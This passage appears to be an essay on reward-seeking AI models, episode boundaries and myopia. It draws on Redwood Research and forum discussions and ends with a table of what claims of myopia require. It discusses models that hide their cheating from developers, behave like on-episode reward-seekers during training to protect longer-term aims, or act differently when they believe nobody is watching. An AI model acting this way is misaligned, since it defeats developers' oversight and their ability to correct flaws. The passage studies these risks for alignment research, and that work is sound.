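Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode need not match a transcript. If a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for confessing how it cheated, the task and the confession are different episodes, even in the same conversation. The essay also describes models that care only about the return credited to their current action. When training gives one reward at the end of an episode, without discounting,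 every action in the episode has the same return, so these models would behave identically in training to models that care about the whole episode.

A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for other episodes as well as its own, perhaps for every copy of the model with the same weights. Text about AI may encourage this, because people usually refer to a model by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual. Training that gives a model a consistent character could strengthen this tendency.

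Whether reinforcement learning then removes the model's concern for reward beyond the current episode depends on whether episodes interact. In the confession example, a beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide its cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw. This would protect later rewards but lower its score for the confession, so training would push against the concern for later reward. The model could become an on-episode reward-seeker, or behave like one during training to protect its longer-term aim. Without such interactions, the concern could survive unchanged.

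One tentative forecast, based on judgement rather than experiment, covers only three types of model in the near future. The probabilities are 55% for on-episode reward-seekers, 25% for beyond-episode reward-seekers that hide their aim during training, and 20% for beyond-episode reward-seekers that don't. According to the reasoning behind the forecast, developers' own testing is also an outer loop. On-episode reward-seekers have no incentive to pass a safety test that affects only later deployment, but beyond-episode ones do, so developers who discard models that fail could end up selecting for models with longer horizons.

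A comment on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that if training rewards only what pays off within a certain period, it should encourage power-seeking only if power pays off within that period, which is currently short. The essay raises the concern that such training might also accidentally create long-term desires. The commenter agrees that this might happen but thinks it supports a much more cautious conclusion than the essay's.

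These motives are difficult to test behaviourally. Redwood Research proposes honestly offering a model control of its own training in an isolated environment. A pure on-episode reward-seeker should give itself the maximum reward, while a model that cared about later episodes might hold back to avoid rejection. But the model may not believe the offer. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes the same obstacle more generally. To find out what a model would do if nobody were monitoring it, for example, experimenters first have to convince it that it is unmonitored.

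### What a claim of myopia requires

In the unit tests, the training process explains the effect of PBT better than the objective or the inner update rule does, and the learned policy adds little. For a large language model, whether the learned policy is myopic is a separate question that we can't answer from evidence about training alone.

| What someone claims is myopic | What they would have to show | What could still make the system far-sighted |
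|---|---|---|
| Objective | Each reward covers only the current step and doesn't include predictions of later results | An update rule that confuses correlation with causation, or an outer loop |
| Update rule | Each update credits an action only with its own effect on the current reward | An outer loop that copies far-sighted learners |
| Training process | No update, comparison or choice between versions favours a behaviour for its effects on later inputs | A longer horizon that the model learned anyway and training never penalised |
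| Learned policy | The model gives up no current reward for later gain, even where episodes interact and it believes nobody is watching | Situations that the tests didn't cover |

The claim about the training process is the most practical to check, because developers can list every step that compares or selects models and run unit tests on the complete process. They can also let training episodes interact so that a model with a longer horizon receives less reward, and gradient descent may then remove that horizon. This could backfire if the model is capable enough to recognise the training pressure and hide its aims. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that rewarding myopic behaviour is therefore unlikely to be enough, and that developers will probably need training methods that act on a model's internal reasoning.
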